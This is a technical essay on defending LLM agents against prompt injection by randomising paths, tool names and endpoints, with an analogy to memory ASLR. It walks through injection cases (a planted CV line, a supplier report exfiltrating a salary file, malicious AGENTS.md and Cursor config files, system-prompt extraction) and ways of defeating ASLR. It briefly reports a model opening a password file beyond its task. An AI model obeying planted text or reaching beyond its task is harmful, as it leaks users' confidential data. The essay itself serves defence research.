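# Randomising file paths, tool names and endpoints to defend LLM agents against prompt injection

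## Prompt injection and the addresses an exploit needs

Address randomisation for AI agents is a possible defence against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a language model will read. An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, for example to open files, search a mailbox or run a program. Each resource it uses has an *address*, an identifier that selects the resource, such as a file path, tool name, port or URL. Some exploits work only if the attacker can put the right address in the planted text. The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, could give every file and tool a new random name for each session, so that an address the attacker wrote beforehand would select nothing. Operating systems already do something similar by loading programs at unpredictable positions in memory.

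### How an agent reads and acts

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) surveys open-source personal agents and reduces their operation to a short algorithm. It starts when an event arrives, usually a message from the user. The harness combines the agent's standing instructions, relevant notes from its memory, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation history into one prompt, then adds the user's message. All the text the model reads at a given step is its *context*. The model replies with text. If the reply contains a tool call (a tool's name plus some arguments), the harness parses the call, runs the tool and appends the result to the context. It then passes the longer context back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a step limit.

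The model can access a file only by writing a string, which the harness matches to the file. The harness can therefore show the model one name and use another internally, which makes address randomisation possible. Prompt injection is possible because the harness returns the file's contents to the same context that holds the user's request.

A *session* is one continuous run of this loop, from when a user opens a task to when the harness discards its working state. Tool results and conversation history are discarded with the session, while memory notes, credentials and installed tools persist. Current software does not always keep sessions separate. Pirch and colleagues attacked four widely used agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw). On all four, a person talking to the agent could extract data from another user's session.

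A *sandbox* is a restricted environment in which the harness runs the tools. Programs inside it can reach only the files and network destinations that the operator allows. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three restrictions as mandatory for coding agents: no network connections except to approved destinations, no writes outside the working folder, and no writes to configuration files. It only recommends blocking reads outside the working folder, and secrets are often stored inside that folder anyway. Agents therefore commonly have access to confidential files, even in fairly careful set-ups.

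### Why the model takes data for instructions

In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model follows the instruction. The candidate needs no access to the system beyond a way to submit a document.

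Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Developers fixed SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent way to separate the two. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes an instruction from a fact. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

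Developers use special tags to mark parts of the context as system instructions, user request or tool output, and models are trained to give each a different authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models internally identify text by its tag. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained classifiers to recognise the tag from the model's internal activations, so the classifiers could not rely on differences in the text. They then put a whole conversation in user tags, including text in the style of a model's own reasoning. Despite the user tags, the classifiers on average gave the reasoning-style text an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and 2% of being user text. A tool result that sounds like a user's command can gain a user's authority in the same way. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large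 Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

Even with better labels, no filter could tell from a sentence alone whether it is content or a legitimate command, because that depends on what the user asked for. This difficulty has little to do with the model. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) considers a document with a sentence asking the reader to send the completed report to the address below. The sentence is content to report if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has told the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

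David C concludes that designers should focus on deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do after an injection succeeds. Address randomisation could be one such safeguard, because the harness applies it regardless of how the model interprets the text.

### A summary request that leaks a file

In the example used throughout, an employee asks an agent to summarise a project folder. One of the folder's dozen reports came from an outside supplier, who has added a passage telling the agent to email the company's salary list to a mailbox the supplier controls. The salary list is a confidential spreadsheet in a neighbouring folder, and the agent can read it. The employee does not know that the passage exists.

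Roughly similar cases have occurred with commercial products. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. In one attack, a document of instructions for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, contained an injection that led to the theft of files.

For the supplier to get the salary list, five things have to happen:

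1. Delivery: the planted text reaches the context.
2. Obedience: the model acts on it.
3. Existence: the target that the text names exists under that name.
4. Permission: the harness permits the resulting tool call.
5. Return: the effect reaches the attacker.

Delivery is almost certain in the example because the employee asked for the whole folder. In other cases, attackers have to put effort into achieving it. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) describes how EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit against Microsoft 365 Copilot, repeated its instructions under many topic headings in one long email, which made a search more likely to retrieve the email. Delivery is also separate from compliance. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) marks the first step at which the injected text is in the context, then replays the agent many times from that point and records whether it complies at any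 later step.

Obedience varies widely with the wording of the injection. In an experiment much like the salary example, Ye and colleagues asked an agent with command-line access and a local file of secrets to summarise a web page that contained a fake user command to upload the secrets. Most of the models they tested complied in 0 to 2% of attempts, and one small open model in 26%. When they added forged reasoning in the model's own style, compliance rose to between 56 and 70%. The page always arrived, the file was always there and nothing blocked the upload, so these figures come close to measuring obedience alone.

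A model that spots the danger does not necessarily stop, either. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites an experiment by Dong and colleagues on a small model, Qwen3-8B. In 47% of the 634 turns where a classifier had correctly flagged an injection, the model explicitly recognised the risk but then took an action that did nothing to defend against it.

An address exists if the harness finds something when it looks up the path or tool name the model wrote. Otherwise, the call returns an error. The condition covers every address inside the victim's system that the planted text relies on, so in the example it could include the name of the email tool as well as the path of the spreadsheet. It does not cover the supplier's mailbox, because that address belongs to the attacker and the harness cannot rename it.

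Permission checks apply rules that the operator sets, and they work the same way whatever a file is called. The protection they give is uneven. Pirch and colleagues tried to harvest stored credentials from four agents and succeeded only against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default.

Many systems still let an attack meet the return condition. All four agents in that case study would message people they had no legitimate reason to contact, and only NemoClaw refused to fetch arbitrary web addresses. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) notes that an operator can stop a file-stealing attack much like the supplier's by restricting either the sensitive files or the outbound channels. An attacker who only wants to cause damage needs no outbound channel, so the return condition is met as soon as the call runs. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems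 Lens* (2026) includes a test of this kind, in which the user asks the agent to delete a cache file and a document changes the target to a source-code file.

### Where randomisation acts

An exploit needs all five conditions at once, so its chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(delivery) × P(obedience) × P(existence) × P(permission) × P(return)

where each factor is conditional on the ones before it. Suppose the harness renames the salary list at random at the start of the session. The supplier's report is still in the folder and still enters the context. The passage still sounds like a command, and renaming a spreadsheet does nothing to the cues of style that Ye and colleagues measured. If a tool call does arrive with the right name, the harness runs it as it would have before, and the email goes out. Only the existence factor has changed.

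It can change a great deal. Take an injection that would otherwise succeed 40% of the time, and suppose the supplier has one guess among a million equally likely names. The product falls to 0.4 in a million. Now suppose the supplier has learned the name, or has found a way to do without it. The product goes back to 40%, because the defence never touched the other four factors. (The figures are only an illustration.)

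Brodt and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb, the software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which lists three things that data theft through a language model requires: the system reads text from strangers, it can access confidential data, and it can send messages out. An agent with randomised addresses still has all three. It can still read the salary list, for example, under the file's new name.

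### Literal and descriptive references

How much an attacker needs the target's address depends on how the planted text refers to the target. The attacker can give the exact address (a *literal reference*) or describe the target and leave the agent to find the address (a *descriptive reference*).

In the literal version of the example, the supplier's passage gives the full path of the salary list, such as `finance/salaries.xlsx`. The supplier might know the path from an earlier contract or guess it from convention. If the harness has renamed the file for this session, the tool returns an error and the exploit fails as written. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* describes an attack of this form, in which the injected text names a particular file and has the agent send its contents to an outside email address.

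In the descriptive version, the passage asks for the spreadsheet that lists staff salaries, without giving a path. The agent can search for it because a summarising agent needs to list folders and open files. It reads through the files, recognises the salary list, and passes the file's current name to the email tool. The supplier never learns this random name, but the existence condition still holds because the agent has just taken the name from the harness.

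An agent may not need much of a description. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) reports a run in which Claude Sonnet 4 only had to email a project update, and only the mailbox was in scope. Without any prompt injection, it opened a file solely because the name indicated that it held server information and passwords. This is a single run with an older model. A random name would have removed that clue, but the file's contents would have been just as easy to recognise.

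The same split applies to tools. McHugh distinguishes the capability an attacker wants from the wording used to request it, and observes that many wordings lead the model to the same tool call. He concludes that, for defenders who match on strings, a fixed allowlist built around one tool name is too brittle. Likewise, an injection that asks the agent to "email" something does not depend on the email tool's name. Injections can also mix the two forms, for example by giving a literal path but describing the tool loosely, and a random name then interferes only with the literal part.

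There is little evidence on which form of reference attackers actually use. Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker who knows an open-source agent's default file locations, log paths and tool names, which is everything a literal reference requires. Brodt and colleagues list reconnaissance, in which the injected text gets the model to discover what files and tools are available, as a separate stage, and they identify it in only one of their 36 cases. They write that in many attacks the attacker has fixed the later steps in advance for a known application.

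That is not a count of literal references, since an attacker can fix every step beforehand without naming anything exactly. Chang and colleagues give an example in which a web page contains instructions for a coding agent to serve its workspace files from a local web server, open that server to the internet and send the attacker the link. This single injection contains the complete sequence but no file path from the victim's machine.

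### The question

The question is whether changing paths, tool names and endpoints every session stops prompt-injection exploits that would otherwise succeed, and which ones. The answer depends partly on how often an exploit needs an exact address, and how hard that address is to learn or guess once it changes each session. The harder part is that the agent needs the random names to do its job, and it reads the attacker's text in the same context where those names appear. A satisfactory answer would also need to measure how many legitimate tasks the agent no longer completes because its files and tools have unfamiliar names.

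## How paths, tool names and endpoints become known to attackers

A random name protects a file or tool only until an attacker learns it. Some names and addresses then stay useful much longer than others, and some work against more targets. An attacker can use the name of a built-in tool against everyone who runs the same software, but the path to a company's salary list is useful only against that company. If a program picks a new port each time it starts, the old port number is useless after a restart.

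### How long an address stays useful

A *universal address* is the same in every installation. For example, developers give coding agents standing instructions in a text file named `AGENTS.md` in the project folder, which OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, reads on startup. Anthropic's Claude Code has an equivalent called `CLAUDE.md`. The tool names and log paths that ship with an open-source agent are also universal, as are the URLs of public services. SC Media reports an attack on Claude Code that smuggled data out in requests to a repository on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models whose URL no harness can change.

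An *installation address* differs between companies or machines but rarely changes once set. Examples are the path `finance/salaries.xlsx` and the name an administrator gives to a custom tool. The attacker has to learn something about the particular victim, but only once.

A *session address* expires when the session ends. Temporary folder paths and local ports (numbers that each select one of the programs listening on a computer) are often session addresses. Randomising names each session would turn universal and installation addresses into session addresses wherever the harness controls the name.

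An attacker can write some paths in a form that works on every machine, even though part of the path varies between users. For example, the code editor Cursor, which has a built-in agent, lists its tool servers in `~/.cursor/mcp.json`. The tilde stands for the current user's home folder, so the attacker doesn't need to know anyone's account name.

When an address is the same for every user, an attacker can prepare an exploit without knowing anything about the victim. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes a malicious `AGENTS.md` found in a customer's Downloads folder. The file contained instructions for Codex to change its own settings and install a malicious software package. A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without asking, under a name the site chooses. Nobody established how this file arrived, but the company's researchers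 reproduced this method with their own web page.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Codex followed the planted instructions in more than 90% of the researchers' attempts. Claude Code followed a different attack, written in a `CLAUDE.md` file, about half the time. These are a security vendor's own figures. Codex follows the planted file only if the user has already worked in that folder, but Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads.

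In this case, the attacker created a file where the harness would look for it, so the planted text did not have to name one that already existed. For the existence condition to hold, the harness must have a rule for loading files of that name. If the harness looked for a different name each session, it would ignore the planted file, but it would also ignore every `AGENTS.md` that developers had written for their colleagues. This is one reason why some names are hard to change.

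### Routes of disclosure

Most universal addresses are public from the start. Anyone can read the source code of an open-source agent, and vendors document the defaults of their commercial products. OpenAI, for example, publishes a list of folders that Codex keeps read-only. Keeping the source private does not help much if users have to install the program. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) describes downloading the published packages of Claude Code, unpacking the compressed code and identifying what a security patch had changed.

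Patches can also point to the next weakness. Elad Meged, a researcher at the security company Novee, reported a series of flaws in the automated workflow that runs Claude Code on Anthropic's code repository. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he says that each patch showed him where the boundary had moved, and so where to look next.

Installation addresses can leak through files that developers commit to a shared code repository. Check Point Research found that Cursor scans every project for a `.cursor` folder and processes any tool configuration inside it. If developers commit that folder, anyone who can read the repository learns which tool servers the project uses. Before Cursor patched the flaw, an attacker who could also edit the repository could change the entry for a tool server that a user had already approved, and Cursor would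 accept the change without asking again.

An agent can disclose addresses because the harness puts tool names and descriptions into its prompt. Pirch and colleagues tested whether a person messaging an agent could extract its system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness supplies at the start. They asked each agent to retrieve core parts of its own code and looked for the prompt in the reply. They counted an attack as successful if any of three attempts worked. The attack succeeded on OpenClaw and NemoClaw but failed on IronClaw and Nanobot. When they swapped the model inside OpenClaw, the same request succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and failed with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.5. They did not tune the wording for each model, so the failures are only weak evidence of resistance.

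The experiment also differs quite a bit from the salary example. The attacker talked to the agent directly and could read its replies, which the supplier cannot do. The prompt came from files on disk, whereas a harness with random names would probably add them only when it assembled the prompt for a session. So the result shows that default tool names can leak this way, but it provides little evidence about session addresses.

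Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a client request a list of a server's tools. Any program that can connect to an unprotected server can therefore get the current tool names, even if the harness has just changed them.

Error messages can also reveal paths. When a program cannot open a file, it often reports the full path it tried. If the harness returns this message unedited, the real path enters the model's context alongside the random alias meant to hide it.

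Logs keep the same information for longer, and other software may be able to read them. Pirch and colleagues installed two skills (add-ons that teach an agent new tasks) and had one read the other's private log file. The read succeeded on all three agents where the test applied. On three of the four agents, a person sending messages could also get a list of the agent's other contacts, which an attacker could use as addresses for sending those people something.

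Transcripts contain tool calls and their results, including any file paths in them, so a user who attaches a transcript to a public bug report also publishes those paths. Sometimes the harness itself publishes tool results. In the workflows that Meged attacked, a bot ran commands from an outsider's bug report and posted the output on the same public thread.

Choosing new names for each session would make many of these disclosures harmless, because old logs and transcripts and committed configuration files would contain expired names. An attacker could still use names from a live tool list or from a reply posted during the session, if they acted before the session ended.

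### What to assume the attacker knows

In their threat model, Pirch and colleagues assume that the attacker has the agent's full source code and knows its default paths and tool names, but has no direct access to the computer or its files. They note that the same assumption is common in operating-system security.

The reasoning is similar to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which holds that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Thousands of installations share one design, so one person who reads the code can expose them all. Developers cannot quickly replace the design, but they can replace a random value whenever they like. The number of attackers who have not yet read the documentation is also very hard to estimate, so the strength of a defence that depends on their ignorance cannot be measured.

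The threat model for address randomisation is an attacker who knows that the harness renames paths, tools and endpoints, how it generates the new names and what they look like, but not which names it has chosen for the current session. An evaluation that kept the whole scheme secret would overstate the protection, because some of it would disappear once somebody read the code.

The threat model covers addresses that are the same in every installation, but not those specific to one installation. For example, an attacker can't learn from an agent's default configuration that a particular company keeps a file called `salaries.xlsx`. The attacker would have to learn that separately or guess it, though it is not hard to guess.

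### Known exploits and the addresses they used

Vendors have fixed flaws in which an address mattered, and one of those addresses was already unpredictable. OSV's *Claude Code Improper Authorization via websocket connections from arbitrary origins* (2025) contains the official advisory for a flaw, publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-52882, in the extensions that connect Claude Code to code editors. The extension ran a small tool server on the user's computer, and any web page the user visited could connect to it. In Visual Studio Code and editors derived from it, the page could then read arbitrary files. It could also run code if the user had a Jupyter notebook open and accepted a malicious prompt.

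Datadog Security Labs explains that the extension assigned the server's port dynamically, so an attacker could not know it beforehand. This provided little protection, because a script on the web page could try one port after another until the server answered. A computer has only 65,535 usable port numbers, so at an illustrative rate of 100 attempts a second, a script would try them all in about 11 minutes. Once connected, it could request the list of tools, so random tool names would not have helped either.

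Anthropic released a patch on 13 June 2025 that makes the server require a secret token. The extension stores the token in a file on the user's computer, and the Claude Code program presents it when it connects. A long random string in the server's address could have provided much the same protection if the server rejected every request without it. Either defence works only if the value is too long to guess and the attacker cannot read it. A web page cannot read the token file, but an agent with access to the user's files might be able to.

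The web page in this attack contacted the server without going through the model, so the attack did not involve prompt injection. *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in Cursor that did. The agent could write files in the project folder without the user's approval. It needed approval to edit an existing file whose name began with a dot, but not to create one. If the project had no `.cursor/mcp.json`, injected text could make the agent create it and add a tool server of the attacker's choice, and Cursor would then run the attacker's code.

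*When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes the attack using the copy of the file in the user's home folder. Both locations are the same for every user. According to SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor*, the flaw's discoverers found that Cursor saved a suggested change to this file and acted on it before the user could accept or reject it.

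If Cursor had looked for its configuration under a new random name each session, a file written to the usual path would have had no effect. The attacker could still have injected an instruction that didn't name the path and just told the agent to add a server to its tool configuration. An agent that can do this for its user can probably find the file. The official record lists the missing approval as the flaw and 1.3.9 as the first fixed version, while Abu and SecurityWeek give 1.3. An approval step works against both versions of the attack, as long as Cursor waits for the user's answer.

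A defender's own rules can also depend on file paths, as they do in Codex. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that the agent can normally write anywhere in the project folder except for certain directories, such as `.git` and `.codex`, which contain settings and scripts that could run code later. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Novee presented a way around this protection in automated workflows where several stages share one folder. An attacker's text could get the agent to write instructions to a file in one stage, and the agent in the next stage would load them as trusted. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, identifies the file as `AGENTS.md`.

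Novee (2026) found the same general pattern in the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. One component marked as safe something an attacker could influence, and another then used it with greater authority.

Renaming `AGENTS.md` for each stage would probably not have prevented this. Every stage needs the project's real instruction file, so each alias would lead to the same file. The agent would edit it under one name in the first stage and read the edited version under another in the second. OpenAI instead separated the stages in its own repository and documented `AGENTS.md` as an untrusted input. According to Underhill, the researchers warned that other organisations with similar workflows may still be vulnerable.

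A list of protected paths, like a literal reference in an attack, covers only the addresses its author thought of. NVIDIA's rule against writes to configuration files avoids this weakness because it applies wherever the files are, but it still depends on recognising which files can affect what runs later. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a code-formatting program that many projects keep in an ordinary dependency folder. An agent could alter that copy without leaving the project folder, and the user's editor might then run it outside the sandbox the next time the user saved a file.

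## What memory address randomisation shows about a single leak

*Address space layout randomisation* (ASLR) makes the positions of code and data in a computer's memory unpredictable. Operating systems have used it since the early 2000s, and attackers have spent much of that time finding ways to learn the addresses.

### What ASLR moves and which attack it blocks

A program's memory is like a long row of numbered boxes, each holding one byte. A box's number is its memory address. When a program starts, the operating system loads the program's code into one stretch of the row and its libraries (collections of functions that many programs share) into another. A third stretch, the stack, holds short-lived data, such as the text a function is working on. When one function calls another, the processor also stores a return address on the stack, which is where it resumes once the second function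 finishes.

A buffer overflow can happen when a program doesn't check the length of its input. If the programmer has reserved 64 bytes, a longer input spills into neighbouring memory and can replace the return address, which lets the attacker choose where the processor continues. Attackers first used this to run instructions sent with the input. When operating systems began to block code in data areas from running, attackers turned to code that was already in memory. The standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads, includes a function that runs system commands, so an attacker who can direct the processor to that function doesn't need to supply any code.

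Attackers need the address of the function they want to call. Without randomisation, this address, like the file name `AGENTS.md`, is the same on every machine that runs the same software. OSv, a minimal operating system for cloud servers, still loads every application at one hard-coded address by default. In *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*, Wollman and Hastings (2026) changed 93 lines of code to randomise the positions of the application and its stacks, and found that boot time, running time and memory use stayed about the same.

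ASLR picks a random shift each time a program starts and moves the code or data by that amount. The program still works because the system calculates the correct addresses while loading it. An address that an attacker wrote beforehand now leads to the wrong place, and using it usually crashes the program. The overflow and the useful function are both still there, but the attacker can no longer predict the function's address.

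### Why one pointer gives away a whole region

ASLR usually moves each region as a block. A library with thousands of functions gets a single random shift, so the distances between its functions don't change. Programs constantly store *pointers*, values that hold the address of something else. Anyone who learns one pointer into a library can calculate the address of everything else in it.

For example, an attacker sees in their own copy of a library that function A begins 1,200 boxes from the start and function B begins 5,700 boxes from the start. A bug in the victim's program then reveals that A is at address 73,200. The library must start at 72,000, so B is at 77,700.

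Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, studied PaX, an early version of ASLR for Linux. PaX shifts three regions independently: the program's code, the area that contains the libraries, and the stack. A leaked pointer into one region reveals where that region is, but not where the other two are. In Wollman and Hastings's version of OSv, the heap (where programs keep longer-lived data) moves together with the application, so a leaked pointer into either reveals where both are.

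The same thing can happen with file paths. If a harness gives a project folder a random name but leaves the names inside it unchanged, an attacker who learns one leaked path can reach every file in the folder whose name they know.

Pointers can leak through fairly small mistakes. In a *format string* bug, a programmer passes a user's text unchecked to a printing function, and certain codes in the text make the function print parts of the program's memory. Shacham and colleagues note that a remote attacker also has to get the printed value back over the network, which can be difficult when the target is a server.

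### The cost of guessing

An attacker without a leak can try to guess the address. *Entropy* measures, in bits, how unpredictable an address is. An address with b bits of entropy has N = 2^b equally likely values, so each extra bit doubles the number of values.

If the layout stays fixed, the attacker can cross off each wrong position. The chance of success within k different guesses is

P = k/N

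The correct position is equally likely to come anywhere in the attacker's order of N possible positions, so the average number of tries is (1 + 2 + … + N)/N = (N + 1)/2.

If the system chooses a fresh layout before every guess, earlier failures rule nothing out. Each guess misses with probability 1 − 1/N, and all k guesses miss with probability (1 − 1/N)^k. The chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^k

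and the average number of tries is N.

PaX gave the library region 16 bits of entropy on the 32-bit computers of the time, so N was 65,536. The average is about 32,769 guesses with a fixed layout and 65,536 with a fresh layout every time. The chance of success grows as follows:

| Guesses | Fixed layout | Fresh layout for every guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.53% | 1.51% |
| 32,768 | 50% | 39% |
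| 65,536 | 100% | 63% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 86% |

Re-randomising at most doubles the average number of guesses an attacker needs, however often the system does it. Shacham and colleagues describe this as a gain of at most one bit. Increasing the randomness from 16 bits to 40 would multiply the average number of guesses by about 17 million.

This calculation applies only when a guess is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Some attacks on PaX needed both the library's shift (16 bits) and the stack's (24 bits). An attacker who has to guess both at once faces 2^40 combinations, about a trillion. If the attacker can confirm one before guessing the other, the possibilities add instead of multiplying, for a total of about 17 million. Re-randomising after every guess would then help by far more than a factor of two, because the part the attacker had confirmed would no longer be correct. A confirmed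 part is a small leak, and the main benefit of re-randomising is that leaked values stop being correct.

### Brute force against a web server

Shacham and colleagues tested a guessing attack on Apache, a widely used web server. The then-current version had no known overflow, so they added one modelled on a real flaw in an Oracle add-on. Their attack reused an address already on the stack, so they only had to guess the library's 16-bit shift.

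Each guess targeted a library function that makes a program pause. A wrong guess crashed the worker process handling the request and closed the connection at once, while a correct guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. Apache replaced each crashed worker with a new copy of the same parent process, with the same memory layout, so the attacker could rule out each wrong guess. In ten trials, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216.

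The conditions favoured the attack because the two machines shared a fast local network and Apache could run 150 workers at once. A slower connection would lengthen the attack but not change the number of guesses needed.

The average time implies roughly 150 guesses a second. At that rate, guessing a 40-bit address would take more than a century on average. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit computers to offer at least 40 bits, and ruled out guessing as a threat to those computers because such a long attack would probably be noticed. *LIPPEN* (Iravani, Peri and colleagues, 2026) gives a much lower range of 19 to 28 bits for conventional ASLR. At 150 guesses a second, an attack would then take between half an hour and ten days on average.

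Wrong guesses cause crashes, so PaX's developers recommended monitoring for them. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would help much. An administrator could hardly diagnose the problem in 216 seconds, and a monitor that shut the server down automatically would let anyone take a website offline by crashing it. If the monitor reacted only to ten crashes in a minute, the attacker could make nine guesses a minute, and the 16-bit attack would take about two and a half days.

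An attacker can sometimes test guesses without causing a crash. The PACMAN attack targets a different defence, in which the processor checks a short secret code stored inside each pointer. Processors run some instructions in advance and discard the results if they aren't needed. PACMAN tested its guesses during this advance work and identified the correct one from small traces in the hardware. This took about three minutes on an Apple M1 chip and caused no error detectable by the program.

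### Reading the layout while the program runs

One response to leaked pointers was *fine-grained* ASLR, which shuffles the functions inside a library, or even individual instructions, so that one pointer no longer reveals where everything else in the library is. In 2013, Snow, Monrose and colleagues argued in *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* that this would not help against an attacker who can use the same leak repeatedly.

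Their attack needs one pointer to some code and a bug that lets the attacker read memory at any chosen address. It runs as a script inside the victim's program, such as JavaScript in a browser, and has four stages:

1. The script reads the whole block of memory around the known pointer. Systems manage memory in blocks of 4,096 bytes called pages, so the rest of that page is safe to read.
2. It decodes the instructions on the page and looks for calls and jumps to other pages. It reads those pages too, and repeats the process.
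3. It searches the collected code for the operating system functions it needs and for *gadgets*, short runs of existing instructions that each perform one small operation.
4. It builds the attacker's program out of the gadgets it has found and runs it.

The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the layout beforehand, because the script discovers it during the attack. The script reads the addresses and uses them on the victim's own machine, so it never has to send them back to the attacker over the network. A descriptive reference exploits an agent in much the same way, since the agent looks up the random name and passes it to a tool.

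Snow and colleagues used a known flaw in Internet Explorer 8 to launch the Windows calculator, a harmless stand-in for an attacker's program. The whole attack took 22.5 seconds. Against Internet Explorer 10, for which no exploit was public, they installed a browser plugin with deliberate bugs, and the attack took 15.4 or 2.3 seconds depending on the bug. The attack didn't need a particularly good starting pointer either. When they tried every page of code in a saved copy of Internet Explorer's memory as a starting point, 78% led to enough gadgets for a working attack.

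They had less success testing the attack on shuffled code, because the applications would not run after an existing tool reordered and replaced their instructions. Instead, they loaded 52 shuffled libraries into a test program and searched its memory for gadgets. They found slightly more than in the original libraries, because the shuffling had accidentally created new ones.

Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues (2020) report in *Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP* that randomising individual instructions once was enough to defeat the gadget-finding techniques of the time. With coarser randomisation, which pointer leaked affected how quickly an attacker found gadgets, but not which gadgets were available.

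### Execute-only memory and expiring layouts

Snow and colleagues' script reads the program's code as data, which computers normally allow. With *execute-only memory*, the processor can run the code but nothing can read it.

Shacham and colleagues describe an earlier system by Yarvin and colleagues that placed small pieces of unreadable code at random addresses and treated knowledge of an address as permission to run the code there. Yarvin and colleagues found that 32-bit addresses were too easy to guess, but judged 64-bit addresses sufficient if each wrong guess delayed the attacker.

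In 2015, Stephen Crane and colleagues applied execute-only memory to whole programs in a system called Readactor. Making code unreadable does not fully hide its location, because the stack and heap must stay readable and contain many pointers to code. Readactor replaces those pointers with the addresses of small, unreadable relay routines. An attacker who reads one of these addresses learns where the relay is but not where the real function is, yet can still run the function by jumping to the relay. Opaque handles for agents have the same problem, because a token that hides a file's address can still open the file.

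The other response is to change the layout while the program is running, so that what the attacker has read goes out of date before the attack is finished. Ahmed and colleagues estimated that the applications they tested would need a new layout at least every 1.5 to 3.5 seconds, depending on the application and on which gadgets the attacker wanted.

Changing the layout that often can slow a system substantially. Snow and colleagues cite a system by Giuffrida and colleagues that re-randomises parts of an operating system as it runs. Re-randomising every second slowed the system by nearly 50%, and doing so every five seconds slowed it by over 10%. Specialised hardware can change the layout much more often. Iravani and colleagues describe Morpheus, a processor design that changes its secret offsets about every 50 milliseconds. It needs two extra bits of storage for every 64-bit word of memory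 and dedicated circuits to translate the pointers.

Safety depends on whether the layout changes between the leak and its use, so elapsed time is only a rough guide. A program that gets a new layout only when it starts is protected against pointers that leaked during earlier runs, but not against Snow and colleagues' script, which reads the layout and uses it within a single run.

### Exploits with and without a leak

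Sammartino and Pasquini (2026), in *HAVE*, measured how the same protections affect different kinds of bug. They wrote four small programs with one flaw each, compiled each program at three levels of protection, and ran an exploit against each version between 30 and 100 times. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

| Flaw | No protection | Partial protection | Full protection |
|---|---|---|---|
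| Stack overflow | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Use of heap memory after its release | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Format string | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| Command injection | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Partial protection included ASLR but left the program's own code at a fixed address. Full protection also randomised that address and made a table of library addresses read-only. The improvement in the last column is therefore mostly, but perhaps not entirely, due to randomisation.

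The stack and heap exploits had no way to learn an address, and both failed in all 100 attempts under full protection. The format string exploit printed an address from memory and calculated the others from it, and it still worked a third of the time. In command injection, a program inserts a user's text into a system command and runs it. This requires no memory address, so randomising memory has no effect. Of the four exploits, command injection is the closest to a descriptive reference.

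The exact percentages deserve some caution. Before each attempt, Sammartino and Pasquini restored the same snapshot of the machine, taken after the program had loaded, so all 100 attempts faced the same memory layout. The zeros are also expected from so few attempts without a leak. Even with only 19 bits of entropy, 100 different guesses would have about a 0.02% chance of including the correct one. Sammartino and Pasquini treat their figures, including the 33%, as lower bounds because a better exploit might succeed more often.

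Results from real software and more adaptable attackers are less clear-cut. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could turn known bugs into working exploits, first without the standard defences and then with them. For ordinary applications, the defences were ASLR and stack canaries, which are secret values placed next to a return address to detect overwriting. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited 107 of these bugs without the defences, and 25 of those 107 with them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 71 without them and 10 with them. Because both defences were on together, the results don't show how much ASLR contributed.

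Some of the successful exploits worked without learning a full address. ASLR shifts memory by whole pages, so the last few digits of every address stay the same. An attacker who overwrites only the end of an existing pointer can redirect it to something nearby without knowing where the region starts. Wang and colleagues report that agents used this method and also guessed a few of the remaining bits.

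### When randomisation works

If the address has enough entropy to make guessing impractical, whether randomisation works depends on two conditions. The attacker must not be able to read the current layout, even through something that runs inside the victim's system, as Snow and colleagues' script did. Any address that leaks must also expire before the attacker can use it.

New names for each session would meet the second condition only if the attacker uses the leaked name after the session ends. The first condition is harder for an agent to meet than for most programs, because the agent has to read its tool names and file paths to do its work.

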